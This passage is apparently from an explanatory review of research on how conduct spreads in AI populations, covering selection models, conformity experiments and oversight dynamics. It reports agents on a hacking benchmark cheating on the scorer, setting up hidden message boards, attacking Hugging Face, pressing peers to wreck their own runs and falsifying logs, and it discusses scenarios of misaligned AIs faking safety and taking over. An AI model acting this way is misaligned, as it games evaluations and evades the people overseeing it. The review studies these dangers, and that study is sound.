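The results depend heavily on the competitive disadvantage of alignment, which the model treats as fixed. If it fell from 10% to 5%, the aligned share at 90% accuracy would rise from 8% to 28%, and at a 2% disadvantage the share would reach 88%. If customers prefer careful AIs, as Amodei says some do, the disadvantage could disappear and alignment would need no insurance value. But the disadvantage could also grow as AIs improve, if waiting for human approval puts an aligned AI further behind rivals that can act within seconds.

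The model also assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently. AISI's tests partly support this, since Mythos 5 misbehaved in only some of its runs. But copies that communicate or share a hidden aim might all act the same way. In that case, a lineage can't reduce its risk by mixing aligned and misaligned copies, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

Coordination between copies makes a good outcome better but much harder to achieve. In the example with a 2% failure rate, a 10% cost and no rewards, perfect targeting would lead to full alignment instead of 20%. But without self-repair, targeting accuracy would have to be above about 99.4%. Even with perfect targeting, alignment would disappear if AIs could do more than about 0.6% as much repair on themselves as people could.

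A more basic difficulty is that whoever restores the AIs may not select for alignment. After a power cut, a company would probably restart every copy of its model without checking which ones had served the public. Any choice it made would favor the copies that make money, so its targeting accuracy for alignment would be close to a half. Model weights are also easy to back up, so few failures may destroy a lineage in the way Lo and Zhao's model requires. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the organizations running AIs may shape selection in ways they leave out, and that they have no record of failures from which to estimate how often one occurs.

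The reward result is easier to apply because customers already choose which AIs to pay for. But customers must be able to recognize alignment, and tests may not reveal it.

### Aligned agents that police one another

If people could no longer reward or punish AIs, the AIs might do it themselves. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests this with a simulated economy of 100 farms, each run by an AI agent. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in winning new farms. Giving beer away makes a farm grow more slowly, so selection works against generosity.

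Each agent follows a short "constitution", a written list of principles that potential trading partners can see. All 100 farms start with the same list. After each round, 40 farms close and new ones replace them, copying the constitutions of the farms that won them. Agents also revise their constitutions based on the latest results, and in each round there is a 25% chance that a farm has one of its principles rewritten from scratch. OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. Each starting constitution had ten runs of 100 rounds.

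Chassang compared four constitutions:

- **Altruists** give at least half of their beer to people and trade with anyone.
- **Enforcers** also refuse partners that don't promise to give people at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcers** also refuse partners that aren't selective about their own partners.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** give people less when a partner doesn't share, and relax their trading rules when the average farm gave less than 40% in the previous round.

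| | Altruists | Enforcers | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer given to people | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Total beer given to people | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Total beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Successful trades | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |

Refusing to trade with selfish partners helped, but it also meant fewer trades. Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than ordinary enforcers, but turned down so many trades that people got almost the same amount of beer from both. Pragmatic norm enforcers produced about as much as norm enforcers but gave people about 25% more.

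Farms became less generous over time in every version. With the first three constitutions, they gave people only about 6% of their beer by the last 20 rounds. Most agents' promises to share became weaker or conditional as notes about seeds and growth took up more of their constitutions, but these agents didn't turn against people outright. The pragmatic farms stayed ahead throughout but also became less generous.

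A simpler mathematical version helps explain this. If all farms are norm enforcers, a lone selfish newcomer finds nobody to trade with and dies out. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with one another, while selfish farms keep everything. If u is the share of farms that are selfish, an enforcer grows at rate 0.5(1 − u) and a selfish farm at rate u, so enforcers grow faster only if u is below one-third. Once repeated changes push u above one-third, selfish farms take over, and a few enforcers are then unlikely to regain control. In an economy of ten farms where changes are very rare, enforcers would be in control only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

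Pragmatic agents avoid this trap by acting selfishly while they are in a minority. They stop sharing before it puts them at a disadvantage, and start again once they are common enough to do so safely. In the mathematical version, they control the economy at least half the time. People get nothing from them in bad periods, but have a better chance of getting something later.

Human societies also maintain good behaviour by punishing cheats, but Chassang notes that AIs would find this harder. When people enforce rules against theft, their own group gains, whereas beer given to people is a pure loss to the farms, even if every farm is generous. In Lo and Zhao's model, however, people give something back.

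The constitutions ranked the same when the smaller model Qwen3-8B made the decisions. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, the pragmatic constitution again did best and the altruists worst. But the pragmatic constitution's advantage may not come only from its strategy, because agents following it were also told how generous the average farm had been. Several of its principles also mentioned sharing, so rewriting one may have done less damage.

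The largest assumption is that agents can see one another's real principles. A selfish farm would gain by publishing a generous constitution and ignoring it, as the display type does in Lo and Zhao's model. Agents could judge one another by past conduct instead, but that takes longer and gives a newcomer time to cheat. The approach also needs many small producers, because a single AI that could grow both barley and hops would be unaffected if others refused to trade with it.

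Chassang also compares rogue AIs to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Doses too weak to kill bacteria favour resistant strains, and AIs could likewise learn to get around weak safeguards. He advises catching misconduct early and containing the agent and anything it has written. This is compatible with Lo and Zhao's warning about strong penalties, which concerns tests that often make mistakes. Chassang also suggests holding back some powerful models, as doctors do with certain antibiotics, so that rogue AIs can't adapt to them before people need them.

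### Training as a selecting environment

Selection can also happen during training, when developers keep the versions that score well and discard the others. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an AI that must sometimes choose between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy in the lineage, and copies that made the other choice leave no successors.

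Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always finishing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage whose copies all do this dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, which takes five generations on average. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

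Selection therefore leads to a lineage that breaks a rule as often as the environment rewards breaking it. If careless graders reward it 5% of the time, the best lineage breaks the rule 5% of the time, with no hidden aim, and if people never reward it, the best lineage never breaks the rule. These exact shares depend on every copy facing the same outcome. If that were true in only half of all generations, the best split in the first example would be 88% to 12%.

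Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of AI in a simulated environment with 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never reward finishing the task. An AI that always finishes it lasts about 1.6 generations. One that gives fixed weights to the task and the rule survives, but it will break any rule if the task is valuable enough. The third kind keeps count of what people have rewarded in each situation and acts accordingly. After 20,000 generations, its growth falls short of the ideal by 0.005 per generation, compared with 0.074 for the AI with fixed weights. Over 100 generations at those rates, the learning AI's lineage would reach about 61% of the ideal size, and the one with fixed weights 0.06%.

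This learning, which the paper calls socialization, can also wear off. Suppose an AI has learned from people never to finish the task in a certain situation, and then trains in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. The table shows how many times the AI must meet that situation there before it breaks the rule at least half the time, and before a first violation becomes more likely than not.

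| Lessons from people | Breaks the rule at least half the time | First violation likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | After 10 | After 4 |
| 100 | After 100 | After 12 |
| 1,000 | After 1,000 | After 37 |

Giving the AI a hundred times as many lessons makes it take a hundred times as long to reverse its habits, but delays the first violation only about ninefold. If 100 copies are running at once, the first violation becomes likely after about four exposures, even if the copies have had 1,000 lessons. An AI that gives recent experience more weight is even easier to corrupt. If each new experience counts for 10% of its judgement, it will reverse its habits within seven exposures, however many lessons it has had.

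The process also works in reverse, so an AI that has learned bad habits in testing can unlearn them among people, but this takes about as many lessons as learning them did. Developers who continue training a model to complete tasks after its safety training would therefore have to keep reinforcing the rules. The paper's experiments, which used small neural networks, suggest that memory and the choice of training target both matter, but they don't establish that large language models learn the same way.

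A developer could instead build in an absolute ban, which later training cannot weaken within the model. This makes most sense if a single violation could be disastrous and people are sure the rule is right. If the rule is mistaken, the AI can never learn that from experience, and a lineage that refuses to do something people sometimes need will lose out to those that do it.

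## How conduct spreads through a mixed population of agents

Selection and retraining change a population of AIs over weeks or years, but imitation can change it within hours. A model's weights determine how it tends to respond to its inputs, and many of those inputs may come from other AIs, as messages, shared files or records of earlier decisions. If those inputs change, thousands of copies can start behaving differently on the same afternoon without any change to their weights.

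An agent can change its conduct by copying other agents while its aims stay the same. This requires no agreement among them, since each agent only has to see what the others are doing and go along with it. A neutral agent that copies a misaligned one is still neutral, but while it does so, its computing capacity serves the misaligned agent's ends. The mix of conduct in a population may therefore differ from what testers would expect after examining each agent alone.

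### The pull of the majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) measured how strongly language models follow one another. Each population had 50 agents running the same model, and each agent supported one of two positions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported, and asked which position it wanted to support. Agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing. The study covered nine models, including versions of Gemini, GPT-5, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, and 100 pairs of positions. Most pairs were political, but a few were matters of taste, such as pizza or pasta.

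When agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, they ended up supporting renewable energy however few of them had supported it at the start. The starting split did matter when they chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. Populations that started evenly split moved to self-identification. When 70% of agents started out favouring biological sex, some runs ended with each option, and when 90% did, virtually all runs ended with biological sex. Populations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved towards self-identification from every starting point.

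De Marzo and colleagues call a population collectively misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if its members started evenly split. A group that would normally pick pizza is misaligned if it ends up with pasta, so the experiments measure how readily agents conform more than how dangerous they are.

They summarize each combination of model and topic with two numbers. Let m be the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone supports position B to 1 if everyone supports position A. The chance that an agent picks A is then close to

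P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The first number, β, measures conformity, or how sharply agents follow the majority. The second, h, measures how far they lean towards A (if positive) or B (if negative). Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with any outside field.

If conformity is strong and the leaning is weak, the population has two stable states, one on each side. De Marzo and colleagues found two stable states for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

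The table below shows how strong a leaning must be, according to the equation, before a population always returns to the position it prefers. It gives the leaning as the chance that an agent picks A when its peers are evenly split.

| Conformity (β) | Chance that an agent with no leaning joins a 75% majority | Leaning needed for the group always to return to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | Just over 50% |
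| 1.5 | 82% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |

In a very conformist population, agents that would choose A nine times out of ten among evenly divided peers can still get stuck on B. This may become more common as models improve. In each of three model families, the larger version tended to conform more than the smaller one, although the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. Larger groups tended to have weaker leanings. The wording of the prompt could also determine whether a particular pair had one stable state or two.

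### A worked tipping point

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 2 and h is 0.1; neither value was measured from a model. An agent whose peers are evenly split picks A with probability ½[1 + tanh(0.2)], or about 60%. If 80% of its peers support B, m is −0.6, and the probability falls to ½[1 + tanh(−1)], or about 12%.

The population stops changing when the share of agents that would pick A equals the share that already support it, which means

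m = tanh[2(m + 0.1)]

This equation has three solutions:

| Balance of opinion (m) | Share supporting A | What happens after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | 99% | The population returns |
| −0.203 | 40% | The population moves further away |
| −0.930 | 3.5% | The population returns |

The middle solution is the **tipping point**. If more than about 40% of agents support A, nearly all come to support it. If fewer do, the population moves to B and stays there, even though every agent leans towards A.

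Now suppose that nearly all the agents support A, and a group joins that will support B whatever anyone else does. If z is the number of committed agents for each ordinary one, and M is the balance of opinion with the committed agents included, the population settles where

M = tanh[2(M + 0.1)] − z(1 + M)

As z rises, the state in which most ordinary agents support A weakens gradually, then disappears at about z = 0.28, when committed agents make up about 22% of all agents. The ordinary agents then move to B.

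If the committed agents then leave, z returns to zero and the first equation applies again. The ordinary agents stay at 3.5% support for A, because that is one of the equation's stable solutions. Each agent sees a large majority for B and picks B, which helps maintain the majority that the next agent sees. No agent remembers the minority that caused the shift to B. Testing one agent alone would reveal nothing wrong, because its leaning towards A hasn't changed.

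Committed supporters of A can bring the population back, and fewer of them are needed because they push in the direction the agents already lean. Once there are about 11 of them for every 100 ordinary agents, or about a tenth of the whole population, the state in which B dominates disappears and the rest can't stay stuck on B. This result is more hopeful for a small aligned minority than those of most models in earlier sections, but it depends on the other agents already leaning the right way.

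De Marzo and colleagues observed both lasting and temporary changes. When they added 35 committed agents to a population of 50 and later withdrew them, the population stayed in its new state on the question of gender and sex. On energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect. The equation also predicted roughly where the tipping points would fall across models and topics, and in some cases a minority of less than 10% was enough to tip the population.

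### Populations that recover

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that populations mostly return to their former behaviour. Their agents monitored computer security and had to decide whether to escalate an alert to a person or dismiss it. Each population had 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers drew 12 random pairs each round, and each agent could remember its last five encounters. Under the instructions, an agent earned 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lost 50 for differing. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with committed agents that always dismissed the alert.

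Even without committed agents, group behaviour was hard to predict from individual behaviour. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing or late. A single agent dismissed the missing-record alert 39% of the time and the late-record alert 34% of the time. In groups whose members could not see one another's reasons, the figures were about 26% and 54%. Groups therefore dismissed the late-record alert about twice as often as the other, although the single agent had dismissed it less often.

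For the second alert, two committed agents out of 12 raised the average dismissal rate among the others from about 54% to 61%. The rate was 66% with four committed agents and 68% with five. Magistrali and Shani had predicted each figure to within one percentage point, using only records from before the committed agents arrived. A constant guess of 65% would also have met their target of five points, so the test was less demanding than it sounds. The method slightly overestimated dismissals in populations of 24 and 48, but the results suggest that companies could learn how susceptible a group of agents is by studying its ordinary work.

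When fresh agents replaced six committed ones, the average dismissal rate returned to about 53%, whether the committed agents had been present for five rounds or thirty. But only five of the eight populations in each group ended within five percentage points of their starting rate. In a separate test, the researchers removed the committed agents without replacing them, and only one of four populations ended that close to its starting rate. In all four, at least three-quarters of the agents later dismissed the alert again for three rounds in a row.

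How strongly agents respond to one another explains the difference between the two studies. In the worked example, a ten-point rise in support for A near the tipping point makes each agent about 19 points more likely to pick A, so small differences grow. In Magistrali and Shani's model, a ten-point rise in dismissals by the other agents leads to a further rise of nine points at most, so differences shrink and only one stable state exists. The margin of error for that estimate includes values slightly above ten points, so a second stable state can't be ruled out.

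The choice of model probably explains part of this. Llama 3.1 8B was also in De Marzo and colleagues' study, where it conformed less than the larger models and had two stable states on fewer topics. Magistrali and Shani tried models from three other families, but these gave nearly the same answers on the alerts in question whatever their peers did, so they could not serve as a test. The two experiments also differed in what agents saw, which was the whole population in one and only their last five partners in the other.

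A population that recovers on average can still do harm before it does. When six of the 12 agents were committed, all eight populations had a sustained spell of dismissals within 60 rounds. If the alert had been real and nobody had looked at it, a later return to normal would not have helped.

### Rules and reasons

Peers had much less influence when a clear rule settled the question. Magistrali and Shani wrote an alert that lacked a required record, so company policy forbade agents to dismiss it. Ordinary agents dismissed it about 1% of the time, and the rate was the same when half the population silently dismissed it every time. When those agents also gave a persuasive reason, the rate among ordinary agents rose to about 5%. At least for this model, peers mainly sway close judgements.

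In one test, letting ordinary agents read one another's reasons blocked the influence of three committed agents, but it also made dismissal much more common before those agents arrived. After they arrived, the dismissal rate rose from 26% to 47% when reasons were hidden and went from 43% to 41% when reasons were visible.

A more careful comparison used six committed agents and the other borderline alert. Real explanations cut the rise in dismissals from 14 percentage points to about 3. But populations that could read the explanations started closer to the level that counted as a sustained spell of dismissals and reached it sooner, after an average of 17 rounds instead of 20. When the researchers replaced the explanations with random words of similar length, five of the six populations never reached that level within 60 rounds. A safeguard can therefore make agents harder to sway and still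 leave the group more likely to make the wrong decision.

### Group size

A company might test a dozen agents and then run ten thousand. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a naming game to study how group size affects agents' behavior. Two randomly chosen agents each say one of two words and score points if the words match. They remember their last five encounters, and nobody tells them to agree as a whole group. The researchers used 11 pairs of words, chosen because they tend to reveal social bias, and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

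An agent that remembers five encounters and chooses between two words can be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to say each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of two to about 10,000 agents. Smaller trials with the models themselves gave closely matching results.

In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had. In other cases, agents with no preference formed groups that nearly always chose the same word, or groups settled on the word their members had at first liked less. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". All four models had similar individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet two formed groups that settled on "her" and two formed groups that settled on "his".

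Luck matters most in small groups, where a word that gets ahead early fills every agent's memory before the other word can catch up. In large groups, early luck averages out, and a slight bias in the agents' responses decides which word wins. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

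This makes separate populations fail together. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups at the smallest of four sizes chose the more popular word 63% of the time, so two such groups would agree only about 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). At the largest size, every group chose that word. Running the same model in many separate large groups would add little variety compared with running it in one. Flint and colleagues didn't add committed minorities to these groups, so their results don't show whether larger groups are easier or harder to tip.

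### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, conduct spread among AI agents that were not part of a conformity study. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises could not be solved in the required way. Agents given these exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and some found an unapproved way to exchange messages.

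METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two of its staff and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. It reports that the agents' main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help with a task it could not solve. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

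For the first two days, most of the agents worked on ways to trick the program they believed would score their tasks. They wrongly thought it would check how they had reached each answer, so an answer obtained by cheating would not be enough. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Early on 11 July, one agent reported a breakthrough, and hundreds of others left their work to join the attack. Participation in it among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% that day.

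This resembles the sudden change at a tipping point, but the agents had another reason to join. They had learned from the report of a breakthrough that the attack was working and might help with their own tasks. An agent that did not care about its peers' approval could have made the same choice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same news without letting them see how others had responded.

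Some of what looks like imitation may also have been similar agents independently having similar ideas. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and new runs began the next evening. Within about a day, agents in those runs set up another board. Five hours later, an agent started the main board without knowing about that one. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes separately, and the first clear case METR found of another agent copying the idea came later.

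### Joining, declining and recruiting

Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before and during the attack stayed out of it. It is unclear from the number alone whether they objected, were busy with something else or ran out of time. Most of the other agents in the total of 1,200 were probably absent during the attack, so the gap between 1,200 and 700 is not a count of refusals. Some of the agents METR counts as participants may have helped only briefly.

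The agents that joined the attack generally recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. METR reports that they went ahead because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they tended to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this, but the investigators did not examine the training.

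Agents objected to one another's actions, using words such as "hold" and "veto". In the examples METR gives, they did so to protect shared work from interference, not to protect outsiders. One agent that had obtained access to another company's service reasoned that it could explore the service because the board had not forbidden it. Another allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes and took the silence as consent. These agents had adopted their peers' rules in place of the ones people had given them.

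Some agents directly recruited others that were near the end of their runs, asking them to try experiments that might ruin their own results but would inform the rest. One recruiter told its target that it had no score left to lose and that the experiment would save hundreds of others. Several agents agreed and broke or ended their own runs. At least one dropped a risky plan because it might fail its own task for too little benefit.

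These sacrifices complicate the view that the agents were neutral and took their task too far. An agent that cared only about its own task would gain nothing by sacrificing its run. Some had already given up on their own scores and so lost little by helping, but even they had to care about something beyond their own task. That concern could be a lasting aim or a habit of cooperation that their training had rewarded.

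Influence was also much less equal than in the experiments. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than others can have as much effect as a larger one.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the incident, to read most of this material. The reading agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR can't rule out that they were deceptive. At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small tests.

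The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that matters to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It stands by its findings but admits that it tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

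### From simple choices to real conduct

In all three laboratory studies, every agent ran the same model. In the incident, about 95% of the agents ran one OpenAI research model and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that conduct can spread among copies and closely related models, but much weaker evidence about a world where benevolent, neutral and misaligned agents come from rival companies. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Agents with less in common might be slower to trust or even understand one another.

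The experiments are also far simpler than the incident. Their agents chose between two words or two buttons, with no tools or plans of their own, and their choices affected no one. The exact tipping points therefore shouldn't carry over to agents that work for days and can affect real companies. The more general lesson, that testers can't infer how a group will behave from how one member behaves alone, is likelier to hold because it appears in all three studies despite their different models, tasks and rules.

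The experiment with a company policy suggests that firm rules protect agents from their peers' influence, but the agents in the July incident broke rules they understood. Following the rule was the correct way to do the task in the experiment, whereas in the incident it kept the agents from getting a passing score, so they had a reason to break it in addition to pressure from their peers. A test of whether agents follow a rule under peer pressure would be more informative if breaking the rule also helped them succeed.

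Lo and Zhao's model of selection mostly assumes that copies in a lineage choose independently. That may stop being true once copies can communicate, since more than nine in ten of the agents on the board in this incident joined the same attack.

Good conduct could spread in the same way. Chassang's farms tried to enforce it by refusing selfish partners, and in De Marzo and colleagues' equation, a committed tenth of the population is enough to restore good conduct if the population already leans toward it. Nobody has yet tested this with AIs that have different aims and something to gain by defecting.

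The July attack ended without the agents changing their minds. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Even so, a new set of agents later found the old message board and took up a method the first group had devised for proving who had written a message. Erasing an earlier board had not stopped agents either, because they built a new one.

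## How far humans keep deciding which agents run

As long as people decide which AIs to train, fund, deploy and shut down, they can favour benevolent agents, even if misaligned ones are faster or more profitable. Switching an agent off works whatever its aims are. To use this power, people have to notice that something is wrong, have the authority to act, and be able to manage without the AI they switch off. They could lose this power suddenly, through one bad decision, or gradually, over years without any dramatic event.

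### The decision about Agent-4

The two endings of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, diverge when the fictional company OpenBrain decides whether to keep using its AI system Agent-4. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 handles much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity. The safety team has found signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, but each could have an innocent explanation. Meanwhile, a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

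After a whistleblower goes to the press, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Some researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the misaligned AI directs a rapid build-up of robot manufacturing and kills everyone once it has enough robots. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Outside researchers join the alignment work, and the company returns to a more transparent design.

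The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first because it found that ending the most plausible. It then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, which was harder because the situation was already so bad. It prefers slowing down to racing but doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

The committee's choice depends on the rival as well as on the evidence about Agent-4. Suppose that pausing gives the rival a 50% chance of taking the lead, and that the rival's AI has a 60% chance of being misaligned. Pausing then carries a 30% risk of ending up under a misaligned AI, so a committee that cares only about that risk should stop if it thinks Agent-4 is more than 30% likely to be misaligned. If a treaty cut the rival's chance of taking the lead to 10%, the threshold would fall to 6%. (This assumes that OpenBrain's slower project would produce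 a safe AI.)

The committee also votes late, after OpenBrain has let Agent-4 run its daily operations, so the vote counts only if Agent-4 doesn't influence the members or obstruct the shutdown. The pauses of 2026 suggest that real developers can still stop their own models, but none of those developers depended on a model as heavily as OpenBrain does.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a loss of control with no such moment of decision. Its first part starts from the fact that AI is better at reaching goals that people can easily measure. If a police force tells its AI to reduce reported crime, the AI can do so by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them.

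At first, people notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the economy grows more complex, they need AIs to find the faults, and those AIs also work towards something measurable. In Christiano's scenario, investors still own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but eventually their advisers only persuade them that they have had an effect. The investors no longer control their money, although they still legally own it. Neutral agents could cause this, since each does what its target rewards.

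The second part of the essay concerns misaligned agents that want influence. These agents do well in training, like Alex, the imagined AI that earns the most reward by appearing safe. They gain more influence if people give more power to AIs that seem nice. People may also fix small failures so well that they never get a warning serious enough to make them act.

Eventually, society depends so much on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures, in which influence-seeking AIs would gain more by seizing what they could than by continuing to behave well. The change could also happen quietly, and military leaders might issue an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. A gradual loss of control can end suddenly, and the final event may look like the cause even though people had lost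 the means to respond years earlier.

### Companies that run on without people

Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition than on the aims of any AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

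Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies find it quicker to deal with one another, and eventually they can mine, build and trade with no input from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Over time, the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't.

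He then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending stays the same because whoever automates next gains a competitive advantage. Shutting down one dangerous company would therefore achieve little if another took its place. Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure.

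A company whose AI really served its shareholders could still destroy the air they breathe, contrary to one objection, because most of the damage may fall on other people. Suppose a factory earns its only owner 10 and does damage worth 100, spread equally over 1,000 people including the owner. The owner gains 10 and loses 0.1, so an AI that served the owner perfectly would keep the factory open, and stopping it would take a government that acts for all 1,000 people.

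### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would reliably intervene. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human work, which AI could make unnecessary.

People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce it. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AIs do the work more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and human approval lose customers. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives companies even less reason to hire them. As wages fall, people account for a smaller share of spending, and companies shift production towards what other buyers want.

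People could get richer while losing influence over the economy. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and people's share of spending falls from 100% to 20%, they can spend 200, twice as much as before, but they direct only a fifth of production. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If their share falls to 2%, they have only 20 to spend and must bid against AI companies for land and energy. They may then be unable to afford necessities, which is absolute disempowerment.

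Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. Once AIs also write, recommend and discuss ideas, a harmful one can spread even if it ruins its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same character with little prompting.

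States have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats had reasons to fund schools and avoid provoking revolts. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect everywhere. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AIs to advise them and to draft and interpret laws.

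Each change also weakens the remedies for the others. A government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profit from automation could use the profits to lobby against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can lose their influence even if each AI correctly follows its instructions, whether it is cutting a company's costs, drafting a ministry's regulations or keeping a lonely person company. Making every AI loyal to its user would not solve the problem, because the users would still be competing. People in a world of neutral agents could therefore lose the power to remove a misaligned one that appeared later, and Lo and Zhao's model suggests that alignment declines once people stop favouring it.

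### A model of the oversight race

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), written mainly by David Johnston of the AI research group EleutherAI, studies a narrower kind of control. It models the work AIs do to build the next generation of AIs. Cooperative work produces successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative work produces successors that are harder to oversee and pass on the same tendency. The model classifies each task separately, so one AI can do both kinds of work.

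| Symbol | Meaning | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| u | Share of AI work that is uncooperative | 5% today |
| h | Human work divided by AI work | 5 today |
| k | Leakage: the fraction of work by people and cooperative AIs that accidentally makes successors uncooperative | 6.2% |
| r | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work | 1 |
| x | Fraction of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed | 28% today |
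| d | Fraction of the corrected work that developers discard instead of turning into cooperative work | 0.7 |

Before any correction, new uncooperative work comes from leakage and from earlier uncooperative work:

G = k(1 − u + h) + ru

The total amount of new work, after subtracting what developers discard, is

F = 1 − u + h + ru − dxG

The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new work:

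u′ = 1.75[(1 − x)G/F − u]

Here u′ is the rate at which u changes over time, where one unit of time passes whenever AI work grows 2.7-fold. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore follow the same path, but the fast one takes less calendar time.

With today's values, G is 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05, or about 0.42. Developers correct 28% of it, which leaves 0.30 out of a total of 5.92. About 5.1% of new work is therefore uncooperative, so the share barely changes. Without human work to dilute what uncooperative AIs produce, the same calculation gives 8%, and the share starts to rise.

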